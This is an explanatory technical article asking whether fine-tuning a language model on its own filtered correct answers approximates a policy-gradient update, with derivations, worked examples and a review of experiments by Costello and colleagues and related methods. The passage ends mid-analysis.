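# Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers as an approximation to policy gradient

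## What are filtered fine-tuning and policy gradient?

Filtered fine-tuning improves a language model by training it on its own correct answers. The model answers each question several times, a checker compares each answer with the known solution, and the developer discards the wrong answers before training. Policy gradient is an older method from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. It also starts from the model's own answers, but it estimates which change to the model would raise the average reward fastest, and it usually uses the wrong answers too, by making the model less likely to give them.

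*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning a model only on its own correct answers approximates a policy-gradient update with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If this is correct, a developer loses little by discarding the wrong answers.

### From tokens to a loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a question $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, that token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, write it with a temperature $\gamma$:

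$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\gamma)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i/\gamma)}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the likeliest token gains at the expense of the others. Entropy, $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and here it falls from 0.83 to 0.44. To write an answer, the model either samples each token at random from these probabilities or always takes the likeliest one, which practitioners call greedy decoding.

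The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in view. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model itself. The $\pi$ comes from "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that chooses actions, which here are tokens. If a three-token answer has token probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 and its log-probability is about −1.02.

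Ordinary supervised fine-tuning takes a question $x$ with a written answer $y$ and lowers the cross-entropy loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, summed over only the answer's tokens. Each training step moves $\theta$ slightly along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. This gradient is called the score of the answer and, like the log-probability, is a sum over tokens. Filtered fine-tuning and policy gradient both add up scores, but they differ in how much weight they give each answer.

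### The filtering loop

Filtered fine-tuning trains a model on selected answers that it wrote, using the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into four steps: choosing the questions, generating several answers to each, selecting the best, and fine-tuning on those. Lambert describes the method as very widely used and poorly documented. It is also commonly called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, after a technique in computational statistics for obtaining samples from a distribution that is hard to sample from, by drawing from an easier one and rejecting the draws that fail a test. Here, the easier distribution is that of all the model's answers, and if the test checks the final answer, the harder one is that of its correct answers.

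In Costello and colleagues' version, the model writes 10 solutions to every training question at temperature 0.8, and the researchers discard those that don't match the known answer. From the rest, they draw a training set with at most one solution per question. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, this set has 2,000 solutions. They fine-tune the latest model on the set in a single pass, and the new model then writes new solutions to replace the old ones. After four rounds, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, solved 57.6% of the test questions on the first attempt, up from 41.9%.

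A model's pass rate on a question, written $p$ below, is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. The two percentages are averages of this rate over the test questions. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. It can be high even when the pass rate is low. For example, a question with $p = 0.1$ has a pass@20 of about 0.88, since twenty independent samples are all wrong with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$.

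### REINFORCE, baselines and GRPO

Policy gradient starts from a quantity to maximise, the expected reward $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$, where the sum runs over every possible answer and $r(y)$ is the reward that the checker assigns. No computer can carry out that sum, and the checker supplies a number with no gradient of its own. A small identity gets around both difficulties. Since the derivative of $\log \pi$ is the derivative of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, we have $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and so

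$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J &= \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is an average over answers sampled from the model, so we can estimate it by sampling some answers, multiplying the score of each by its reward, and taking the mean. This estimator is REINFORCE, the basic form of policy gradient. The derivation needs on-policy samples, meaning answers drawn from the current model. After even one training step, the old answers are slightly stale because they were sampled before the model was updated.

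The same identity has a consequence that matters throughout the subject. Set the reward to 1 for every answer. The expected reward is then 1 whatever the parameters are, its gradient is zero, and therefore the average score over the model's own samples is zero. Subtracting a fixed number $b$ from every reward thus leaves the expected gradient alone:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta J$$

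The number $b$ is a baseline, and the difference $r(y) - b$ is the advantage of the answer. Lambert explains that an estimate from a handful of samples varies a great deal from one batch to the next, and that a baseline near the average reward reduces this variation. If the model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, rewards of ±1 average 0.8. With that average as the baseline, a right answer has an advantage of 0.2 and a wrong one −1.8, so the update weights the rarer outcome more heavily.

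Earlier systems for language models often trained a second network, about as large as the first, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with a group of answers to the same question. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples $G$ answers, subtracts the mean reward of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

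When each answer is scored only as right or wrong, the formula takes just two values. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives them for a group of $G$ answers, $k$ of which are right. The expressions there simplify to $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for each right answer and $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$ for each wrong one. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used groups of 64. If one answer in such a group is right, its advantage is about 7.9, and each of the 63 wrong answers has an advantage of about −0.13. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing.

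Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, because the standard deviation is smallest for those questions. Bay and Yearick note that, in the limit of large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a stretched version of the pass rate $p$, instead of the gradient of $p$ itself. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division for this reason. GRPO as published also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy, but neither safeguard is part of the advantage formula.

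### Four answers to one question

*DeepSeekMath* puts supervised fine-tuning, filtered fine-tuning and GRPO into a single formula. The update is a weighted sum of scores, and the methods differ in where the answers come from and what weight each one receives. For example, suppose a model is asked, "A shop has 17 boxes of 6 pens and sells 25 pens. How many are left?" The reward is +1 or −1, as in Costello and colleagues and in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), and the model samples these four answers.

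| Sampled answer | Checker | Filtered fine-tuning | REINFORCE | REINFORCE, group mean as baseline | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 17 × 6 = 102, and 102 − 25 = 77 | right | 1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.58 |
| B: 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102, and 102 − 25 = 77 | right | 1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.58 |
| C: the equations of A in other words | right | 1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.58 |
| D: 17 × 6 = 112, and 112 − 25 = 87 | wrong | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.73 |

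Only the sign of each weight and its size relative to the others in its column matter, because the developer sets the step size anyway and can offset any constant that multiplies the whole column. Filtered fine-tuning makes A, B and C more likely and ignores D. The other three methods also use D, and GRPO gives this one wrong answer as much total weight as the three right ones together. Bay and Yearick prove that this balance holds for every group with both right and wrong answers, and that the GRPO update always points along the difference between the mean score of the right answers and the mean score of the wrong ones. If all four answers were wrong, filtered fine-tuning and GRPO would not change the model, whereas REINFORCE without a baseline would make all four less likely. If all four were right, GRPO would again make no change, while filtered fine-tuning would train on every one.

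Answer D also shows how coarse these weights are. A and D are identical through "17 × 6 =", then A continues with 102 and D with 112. This position is a fork, the first place where two answers with the same beginning differ. D's only mistake is the multiplication; the subtraction after it is sound. Yet every token of D gets the negative weight, including the opening it shares with A. Working out which tokens earned the reward is the problem of credit assignment, and none of these methods attempts it. *RL in Name Only* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) criticises GRPO for splitting the credit for an answer evenly over its tokens. Filtered fine-tuning does the same by giving every token of a correct answer a weight of 1.

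### How the filtering methods developed

Filtered fine-tuning descends from expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and applied to the board game Hex. They trained a neural network, the apprentice, to imitate the moves that a slow tree search, the expert, chose. The improved network then guided the search to better moves, which became the next targets for imitation. In the language-model versions, a filter replaces the search. The model writes ordinary answers, and the filter selects a training set that is better than the model's average output.

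In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the cycle to written reasoning and already described it as an approximation to policy gradient. Their model produces one solution per question by greedy decoding. When it fails, it tries again with the correct answer as a hint, which they remove from the text before training. To avoid overfitting, each round trains the original model, rather than the latest one, on the new solutions. The rounds continue until performance stops improving.

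Two variants from 2023 replaced greedy decoding with random sampling, but their other design choices were opposite. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) draw several answers per prompt from the current model, fine-tune that same model on the highest-reward answer to each prompt, and repeat until the reward levels off. They had in mind graded rewards for helpful and harmless replies, for which a single best answer makes sense. With a right-or-wrong checker, A, B and C above would tie. When Xiong and colleagues use the name RAFT for mathematics, they keep every answer with the top reward.

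Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, use only one round in the method they named rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They take a model already fine-tuned on human solutions and generate 100 answers per question at temperature 0.7. They remove the wrong answers and then the duplicates, counting two answers as duplicates if they contain the same equations in the same order, so A and C would count once. They add the remaining answers to the human solutions and fine-tune the original pre-trained model on the combined set. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, about 53 of the 100 answers were correct, but only about 5 of those were distinct.

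Singh and colleagues derive their method, ReST-EM, from the expectation-maximisation algorithm, hence its name. Each round samples answers randomly from the latest model, then fine-tunes the base model, as STaR does. ReST-EM draws 32 answers per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem, and keeps at most 10 per problem so that easy problems do not dominate the fine-tuning data. On their mathematics benchmark, the second and third of three rounds each scored higher than a single round with three times as many samples per problem. Costello and colleagues instead fine-tune the latest model in each round, as RAFT does.

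## What does the symmetric-gradient argument claim?

According to the symmetric-gradient argument, making a wrong answer less likely changes a model in the same way as making a right answer more likely. Costello and colleagues make this argument in a short passage of their related-work section. In the heading, they call fine-tuning on filtered answers "a special case of policy gradient", but in the text they conclude only that it approximates policy gradient.

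### The derivation, line by line

The starting point is the REINFORCE formula, with the score of each answer written out as a sum over its tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\, r(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

Costello and colleagues then set the reward to +1 for a right answer ($y^+$) and −1 for a wrong one ($y^-$), and everything up to this point is standard.

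The next sentence introduces the assumption. Because errors in mathematics problems are localised, they write, the gradient of the wrong answer is "of equal magnitude but opposite sign" to that of the right answer at the steps where the two differ. In symbols:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In this argument, "gradient" must mean the score before multiplying by the reward. If it included the reward, the two contributions would add up to zero and the model would not change.

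They now add the contributions of one right and one wrong token. The reward of −1 puts a minus sign in front of the wrong token's score, and the assumption supplies a second minus sign:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = 2\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The wrong token has disappeared from the right-hand side. Costello and colleagues observe that what remains mirrors the cross-entropy loss on right answers,

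$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}),$$

since a training step that lowers this loss follows the scores of the right tokens. They conclude that filtering and fine-tuning amount to an implicit form of reinforcement learning.

Answers A and D to the question about pens diverge where A has 102 and D has 112. If the argument is right, making 112 less likely at that point changes the parameters exactly as making 102 more likely does. This makes some intuitive sense, because the probabilities at one position add up to 1, so other tokens gain whatever 112 loses, and 102 will probably be one of them. But this intuition doesn't determine the size of the change, and tokens other than 102 can gain too.

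### What the derivation takes for granted

The key sentence uses "because" to join two separate claims. The first is that errors are localised, meaning that a wrong answer differs from a right one in only a few places. The second is that the two gradients at each of those places are equal and opposite. Even if an answer goes wrong at exactly one token, the gradients there can differ in size or fail to point in opposite directions, so evidence for localised errors would not be enough to establish the equation.

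The equation also requires two answers that begin the same way, since the same $y_{<t}$ appears in both terms. Among several answers to one question, some usually do. In a training run with groups of six answers, *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) found only 12 groups out of 6,700 in which no answers shared an opening. But the shared opening may be short, and the answers that share it may be all right or all wrong.

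Two answers that share a beginning also don't necessarily diverge at the mistake. Answer B to the pen question starts with "10 × 6" and answer D with "17 × 6", so they differ from the first token. Both openings are sound, and answer A starts like D and gets the right result. The substitution would treat 17 as the error if it were applied to B and D.

After the fork, the tokens in the two answers follow different text, so the equation does not cover them. In A and D, these are the tokens of the subtraction. The argument holds only if the scores of these later tokens are also opposite or are too small to matter. Small scores are plausible for routine steps, because a token that the model was almost certain to write has a score close to zero. Costello and colleagues do not discuss this.

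The derivation matches one right answer with one wrong answer, whereas policy gradient weights them by how often the model produces each. If the pass rate on a question is $p$, the expected update with rewards of ±1 is $p$ times the mean score of the right answers minus $1-p$ times the mean score of the wrong ones. One-to-one matching is therefore correct only when $p = 0.5$. Before training, Gemma-2-2B gave about 1.4 wrong answers for each right one on GSM8K. On the programming problems in the same paper it solved 0.9%, which is about 110 wrong answers for each right one. Because the average score over the model's own samples is zero, the mean scores of right and wrong answers point in opposite directions, but they have the same length only when $p = 0.5$.

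The filtering procedure also changes the weights between questions. REINFORCE gives a question's right answers a total weight in proportion to its pass rate, so a question with $p = 0.9$ counts nine times as much as one with $p = 0.1$. Costello and colleagues keep at most one solution per question. With ten attempts at each, the easier question almost certainly yields a right answer and the harder one does with probability $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$, so the ratio of their expected weights falls from 9 to about 1.5. This update differs from REINFORCE's, though it may well be an improvement because it stops easy questions from dominating.

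Finally, the REINFORCE formula takes an expectation over fresh samples from the current model at temperature 1. Costello and colleagues sample at 0.8. They also generate each round's training set before training on it, so unless all 2,000 examples go into a single update, most updates use answers from a slightly older version of the model.

### The opening that both answers share

The last step of the derivation goes from a difference at one position to a loss summed over the whole answer, and it contains a mismatch that is easy to miss. The comparison of updates below uses A and D as the pair and treats each number as one token.

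| Part of the answer | Pair with rewards +1 and −1 | Pair after the substitution | Filtered fine-tuning on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 6 =", the same in both | the scores cancel | 0 | score of each token |
| 102 in A, 112 in D | score of 102 minus score of 112 | twice the score of 102 | score of 102 |
| the rest, after different numbers | scores of A's tokens minus scores of D's | no result | score of each token |

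In the first row, the two answers have identical tokens in identical contexts, so their scores are the same and cancel exactly under rewards of +1 and −1. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) describes the same cancellation in GRPO. With one right and one wrong answer in the group, the reward has no net effect on the shared opening and acts only from the point where the answers diverge. In larger groups, length corrections and unequal numbers of right and wrong answers leave a small net effect on the opening.

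Cross-entropy on A has no opposing term to cancel its gradient on the opening tokens. It raises the probability of "17", "×", "6" and "=" along with that of 102, so four of the five tokens up to and including the fork receive a push that the paired update does not contain. The factor of 2 would only rescale the step if it applied to every token, but the paired update gives the opening tokens a weight of 0 and the fork a weight of 2, while filtered fine-tuning gives both a weight of 1.

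A defender of the argument could reply that the extra pushes average out. If the choice of a token doesn't affect whether the answer is right, and the samples are on-policy, its average score over the right answers is zero, just as it is over all answers. Training on the shared opening then adds noise without a consistent direction. I think this is a fair defence of filtered fine-tuning, but it relies on averaging over many samples, not on pairs or symmetric gradients. It is also weaker at a temperature of 0.8, because the most likely tokens then appear too often in the training set, which gives the pushes a consistent direction.

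Some evidence suggests that the difference matters in practice. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) sorted tokens by part of speech and measured how much of the total increase in log-probability went to each class. When updates used only right answers, the increase went mainly to template tokens such as symbols and determiners. GRPO put more of it on nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link steps of reasoning. The proposed explanation is that right and wrong answers to the same question share most of their template, so the template's contribution cancels when training uses both.

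Other researchers have split the ±1 objective in the same way without making the substitution. *SRFT* (2025) separates it into a part that raises the probability of right answers, which resembles supervised fine-tuning, and a part that lowers the probability of wrong ones, and keeps both. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives stability as a different reason for dropping wrong answers. The log-probability of a right answer can't rise above zero, but that of a wrong answer can fall without limit, and training that keeps lowering it can ruin the model. The same paper treats wrong answers as risky to use but not redundant, because hard questions supply few right answers and, without the wrong ones, the model stays close to the distribution it sampled from until it generates new answers.

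### What happened in the experiments

Costello and colleagues tested the procedure on GSM8K and on CodeContests, a collection of competitive-programming problems for which the checker runs each program and compares its output with the expected output. They kept 2,000 examples per round for GSM8K and 1,000 for CodeContests. They evaluated the models on 500 GSM8K test questions and 140 CodeContests problems, sampling at temperature 0.7. These are the results in per cent.

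| Model and benchmark | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | pass@1 | 41.9 | 52.5 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| | pass@20 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | pass@1 | 66.4 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 | – |
| | pass@20 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.2 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, CodeContests | pass@1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
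| | pass@50 | 5.70 | 7.14 | 9.20 | 9.20 | 7.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B, CodeContests | pass@1 | 5.10 | 7.30 | 7.60 | 7.90 | – |
| | pass@50 | 15.0 | 18.5 | 17.8 | 18.5 | – |

The first round produced most of the GSM8K gain, 10.6 of 15.7 points for the smaller model and 14.7 of 16.0 for the larger. Pass@20 barely changed after that. The smaller model solved 380 of the 500 questions at least once in 20 attempts before training, 415 after one round and 416 after four. The later rounds made it more reliable on questions it could already solve sometimes, but added almost no new ones. Costello and colleagues interpret the flat pass@20 in two ways. In their introduction, they take it as a sign that the model keeps its diversity. In a later section, they say it suggests a form of mode collapse, in which the model converges on a narrower set of confident answers. Pass@20 doesn't show which interpretation is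 right, because a question counts as solved whether the model finds twenty different solutions or repeats one.

LLaMA-70B went from 78.6% to 91.5% on GSM8K after one round with 6,000 examples, while LLaMA-1B went only from 18.2% to 20.8%. Gemma-2-2B's counts on CodeContests are too small to interpret with confidence, because its pass@50 figures correspond to 8, 10, 13, 13 and 11 solved problems out of 140.

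Part of the GSM8K gain may come from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. Costello and colleagues count an answer as right only if it matches the reference exactly, including formatting, and their prompt asks for the result on a new line after four hash signs. A model that learns to follow this format reliably will score higher even if it calculates no better. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), from Google, lists 62.6% for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and 88.1% for the 9B version, both without further training. Both are higher than the scores that Costello and colleagues reached after training, though the numbers are not directly comparable because the prompts and sampling settings may differ.

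### What the controls compare

To see what the filter contributes, Costello and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B for a single round on several other training sets. With 2,000 examples each, the GSM8K results were:

| Training set | Pass@1 | Pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 76.0 |
| Its own answers, unfiltered | 45.1 | 71.6 |
| Its own correct answers | 52.5 | 83.0 |
| Human-written solutions | 45.5 | 83.0 |
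| Correct answers from Gemma-2-9B | 54.0 | 83.8 |

On GSM8K, filtering for correct answers raised the score by 7.4 points on the first attempt and 11.4 points over 20 attempts. On CodeContests, it made almost no difference to the first-attempt score after one round (0.84% with the filter and 0.85% without).

Training on unfiltered answers raised pass@1 by 3.2 points, even though a random selection of the model's own answers carries no information about which are right. At temperature 1, the expected first step would be zero, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples. The sampling temperature of 0.8 is a likely reason for the gain. Training on these sharper samples makes the model more consistent, which would raise pass@1 but lower the chance that any of 20 attempts succeeds, and pass@20 did fall. The same sharpening presumably accounts for some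 of the gain with filtered answers.

The last two rows bear on whether the training answers must come from the model itself, as policy gradient requires. Training on human-written solutions gave much worse first-attempt results than training on the model's own, which fits that requirement, but training on correct answers from the larger Gemma model gave slightly better ones. The answers may only need to resemble the model's usual writing, rather than be sampled from the model.

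None of these runs tests the derivation. Filtered fine-tuning ignores wrong answers, and the unfiltered control trains on them as if they were right. The argument is about giving wrong answers a weight of −1, and Costello and colleagues never train a model that way. They also report no runs with REINFORCE, GRPO or any other policy-gradient method, and no gradient measurements. A direct test would compute the update twice from the same fresh samples, once with the wrong answers at −1 and once without them, and compare the directions. Another would train the same starting model with each rule and compare the scores.

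The improvement on GSM8K would therefore look much the same even if right and wrong answers had quite different gradients. Filtered fine-tuning only has to move the model in a direction that raises the pass rate. It can do this without any symmetry, because when right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the wrong answers add nothing to the REINFORCE gradient.

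## Is filtered fine-tuning ever exactly a policy gradient?

Filtered fine-tuning is exactly a policy gradient at the first training step after sampling, if the samples come from the current model at temperature 1 and the developer keeps every right answer. With rewards of 1 and 0, filtered fine-tuning and REINFORCE then give the same update on every batch, except for the step size. With rewards of +1 and −1, the expected policy gradient is exactly twice the expected filtered update, whether or not errors are localised. Recipes that keep a fixed number of right answers per question also follow a policy gradient, but for a different objective.

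### Rewards of 1 and 0

For $N$ sampled answers to one question, the REINFORCE estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i S_i, \qquad S_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

When correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, only the scores of the correct answers remain in the REINFORCE sum. A cross-entropy step on those answers moves in the same direction. For the pen question, REINFORCE gives $(S_A + S_B + S_C)/4$, and cross-entropy averaged over the three kept answers gives the same sum divided by 3. The divisor affects only the step size, as long as it is the same for every question in the batch.

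Zelikman and colleagues made this observation about their STaR method in 2022. They wrote its expected reward with an indicator function, which is 1 when the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, and took the gradient. The indicator sets the gradient of every failed solution to zero, which has the same effect as filtering those solutions out. They also named two ways STaR departs from this gradient. First, it decodes greedily instead of sampling, which makes the estimate less noisy but biases it, because a question with a pass rate of 0.4 contributes nothing if the greedy answer is wrong. Second, it takes many training steps on the same answers (40 in the first round, and 20% more in each round after that), and only the first of those steps is on-policy.

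STaR also departs from policy gradient in two ways that the paper doesn't list. First, each round restarts training from the original model, so from the second round on, even the first step uses answers from a different model than the one being trained. Second, the derivation covers only solutions that the model wrote without a hint, because solutions written with the correct answer given come from a different distribution.

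Other details of the training recipe can also make the update differ from the policy gradient. REINFORCE counts a solution five times if the model wrote it five times, so removing duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues do, shifts weight from common solutions to rare ones. Averaging the loss over each answer's tokens, instead of summing it, gives more weight to the tokens of short answers.

### Rewards of +1 and −1

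Let $c_i$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The signed reward is then $r_i = 2c_i - 1$, and for any batch

$$\sum_i r_i S_i = 2\sum_i c_i S_i - \sum_i S_i$$

The first term on the right is twice the filtered update. The second is the sum of all the scores, right and wrong together, and its expectation is zero when the samples come from the current model. Taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\,S\,] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\,c\,S\,]$$

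Costello and colleagues arrive at the same factor of two by assuming that the scores of a right and a wrong token are equal and opposite. The identity makes no assumption about individual answers. If $\mu_+$ is the mean score of the right answers and $\mu_-$ that of the wrong ones, the zero average means that

$$p\,\mu_+ = -(1-p)\,\mu_-$$

The symmetry therefore holds between two averages, each weighted by how often the model gives that kind of answer, but it need not hold for any particular pair of answers.

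To see the difference, suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and can give only two answers, a right one with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and a wrong one otherwise. The score is $1-p$ for the right answer and $-p$ for the wrong one. At a pass rate of 0.25, the scores are 0.75 and −0.25, so they have opposite signs and the right answer's score is three times as large in magnitude.

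| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| Score | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Score × reward of 1 or 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Score × reward of +1 or −1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The last expected update is exactly double the one above it, even though the two scores are far from equal and opposite. The model gives three wrong answers for each right one on average, and under signed rewards those three together contribute 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, the same as the right answer. If we instead pair one right answer with one wrong one, their contributions actually sum to 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, while the substitution by Costello and colleagues gives 1.5.

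### How noisy the two updates are

Updates with equal averages can still differ in quality, because a developer sees only a finite batch. Halving the signed update gives it the same average as the filtered one, so their variances can be compared directly. Both are REINFORCE estimates with rewards of 1 and 0, using a baseline of one half for the halved signed update and zero for filtered fine-tuning.

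In the two-answer model, the variance of a one-sample estimate with baseline $b$ is $p(1-p)(1-p-b)^2$. At a pass rate of 0.25, this is about 0.105 for the filtered update and 0.012 for the halved signed update, a ninth as much. At a pass rate of 0.9, the halved signed update has sixteen times the variance of the filtered one. The filtered update is then 0.1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while the halved signed update is 0.05 for a correct answer and 0.45 for a wrong one.

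The two-answer model leaves out a large source of noise. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, splits the variance of an update that uses only right answers into two parts. One comes from the random number of right answers in the group, and the other from the differences among those answers. The two-answer model has only one right answer, so the second part is zero. Real answers can run to hundreds of tokens, and two right answers may share few of them, so the second part probably accounts for most of the variance.

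The comparison changes if we assume that such differences account for nearly all the noise and are equally large among right and wrong answers. The variance is then proportional to the average squared weight of an answer. This average is $p$ for filtered fine-tuning, which gives a weight of 1 to a fraction $p$ of the samples and 0 to the rest. It is one quarter for the halved signed update, which weights every sample by plus or minus one half, and $p(1-p)$ for an update with a baseline equal to the pass rate. The variances below are relative to that of the filtered update.

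| Pass rate | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved signed update, only two possible answers | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Halved signed update, many varied answers | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Pass rate as baseline, many varied answers | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

When answers vary, the signed update is noisier than filtering on hard questions and less noisy on easy ones, roughly the reverse of the two-answer result. Using the pass rate as a baseline gives less noise than filtering at every level of difficulty. Measurements fit the varied-answer case better than the two-answer case. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) found that subtracting a baseline generally reduced the variance of the gradient, especially with few samples per question, though no theorem guarantees this for their method. Wrong answers can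 therefore help cancel noise in a real batch even when they are redundant in the expected update.

### How each recipe weights the questions

So far the comparison has been within a single question. Training covers many, and the recipes differ in how much each question counts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, put the common methods into one form. If the weight of an answer depends only on whether it is right and on how many others in its group are right, the expected update for a question is the gradient of some function $h(p)$ of its pass rate:

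$$\nabla_\theta\, h(p) = h'(p)\, \nabla_\theta\, p$$

The factor $h'(p)$ is the weight of the question. For both REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and filtered fine-tuning that keeps every right answer, $h(p) = p$, so every question has a weight of 1. For GRPO with large groups, $h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which Bay and Yearick also found, so the weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

Averaging the scores of the right answers question by question, instead of adding them up, changes the objective to nearly the logarithm of the pass rate. The proof takes one line:

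$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,c\,S\,]}{p} = \mathbb{E}[\,S \mid \text{the answer is right}\,]$$

The mean score of the right answers is thus exactly the gradient of $\log p$. Tajwar and colleagues prove this in their first theorem, and Davis and Recht also prove it. If a developer samples answers to each question until a set number are right, then takes one step on those right answers, the step follows an unbiased estimate of this gradient.

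In practice the number of samples is fixed, and on some questions they are all wrong. Suppose the developer draws $N$ answers, averages the scores of the right ones, and skips the question if there are none. Whenever there is at least one right answer, the expected update is $\nabla_\theta \log p$; otherwise it is zero. The overall expectation is therefore

$$\big[1-(1-p)^N\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log p$$

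The factor in brackets is the question's pass@$N$. With ten samples, it is almost 1 for a question with a pass rate of 0.8 and about 0.65 for one with a pass rate of 0.1.

Tajwar and colleagues show what this factor does to the objective. The logarithm has the expansion

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

and $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ samples are all wrong. Differentiating term by term gives

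$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}3 + \cdots$$

With $N$ samples, the expected update is exactly the first $N$ terms of this series. One sample gives the ordinary pass-rate gradient, and more samples bring the objective closer to the logarithm. In REINFORCE, extra samples only reduce the noise. Davis and Recht's formula for a finite number of samples is the same objective plus a constant.

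The result also settles what a recipe that keeps one example per question optimises. A right answer chosen at random has the same expected score as the average over all the right answers, so choosing one adds noise but leaves the expectation alone. With ten attempts and at most one kept solution, as in Costello and colleagues, the first step follows the objective

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

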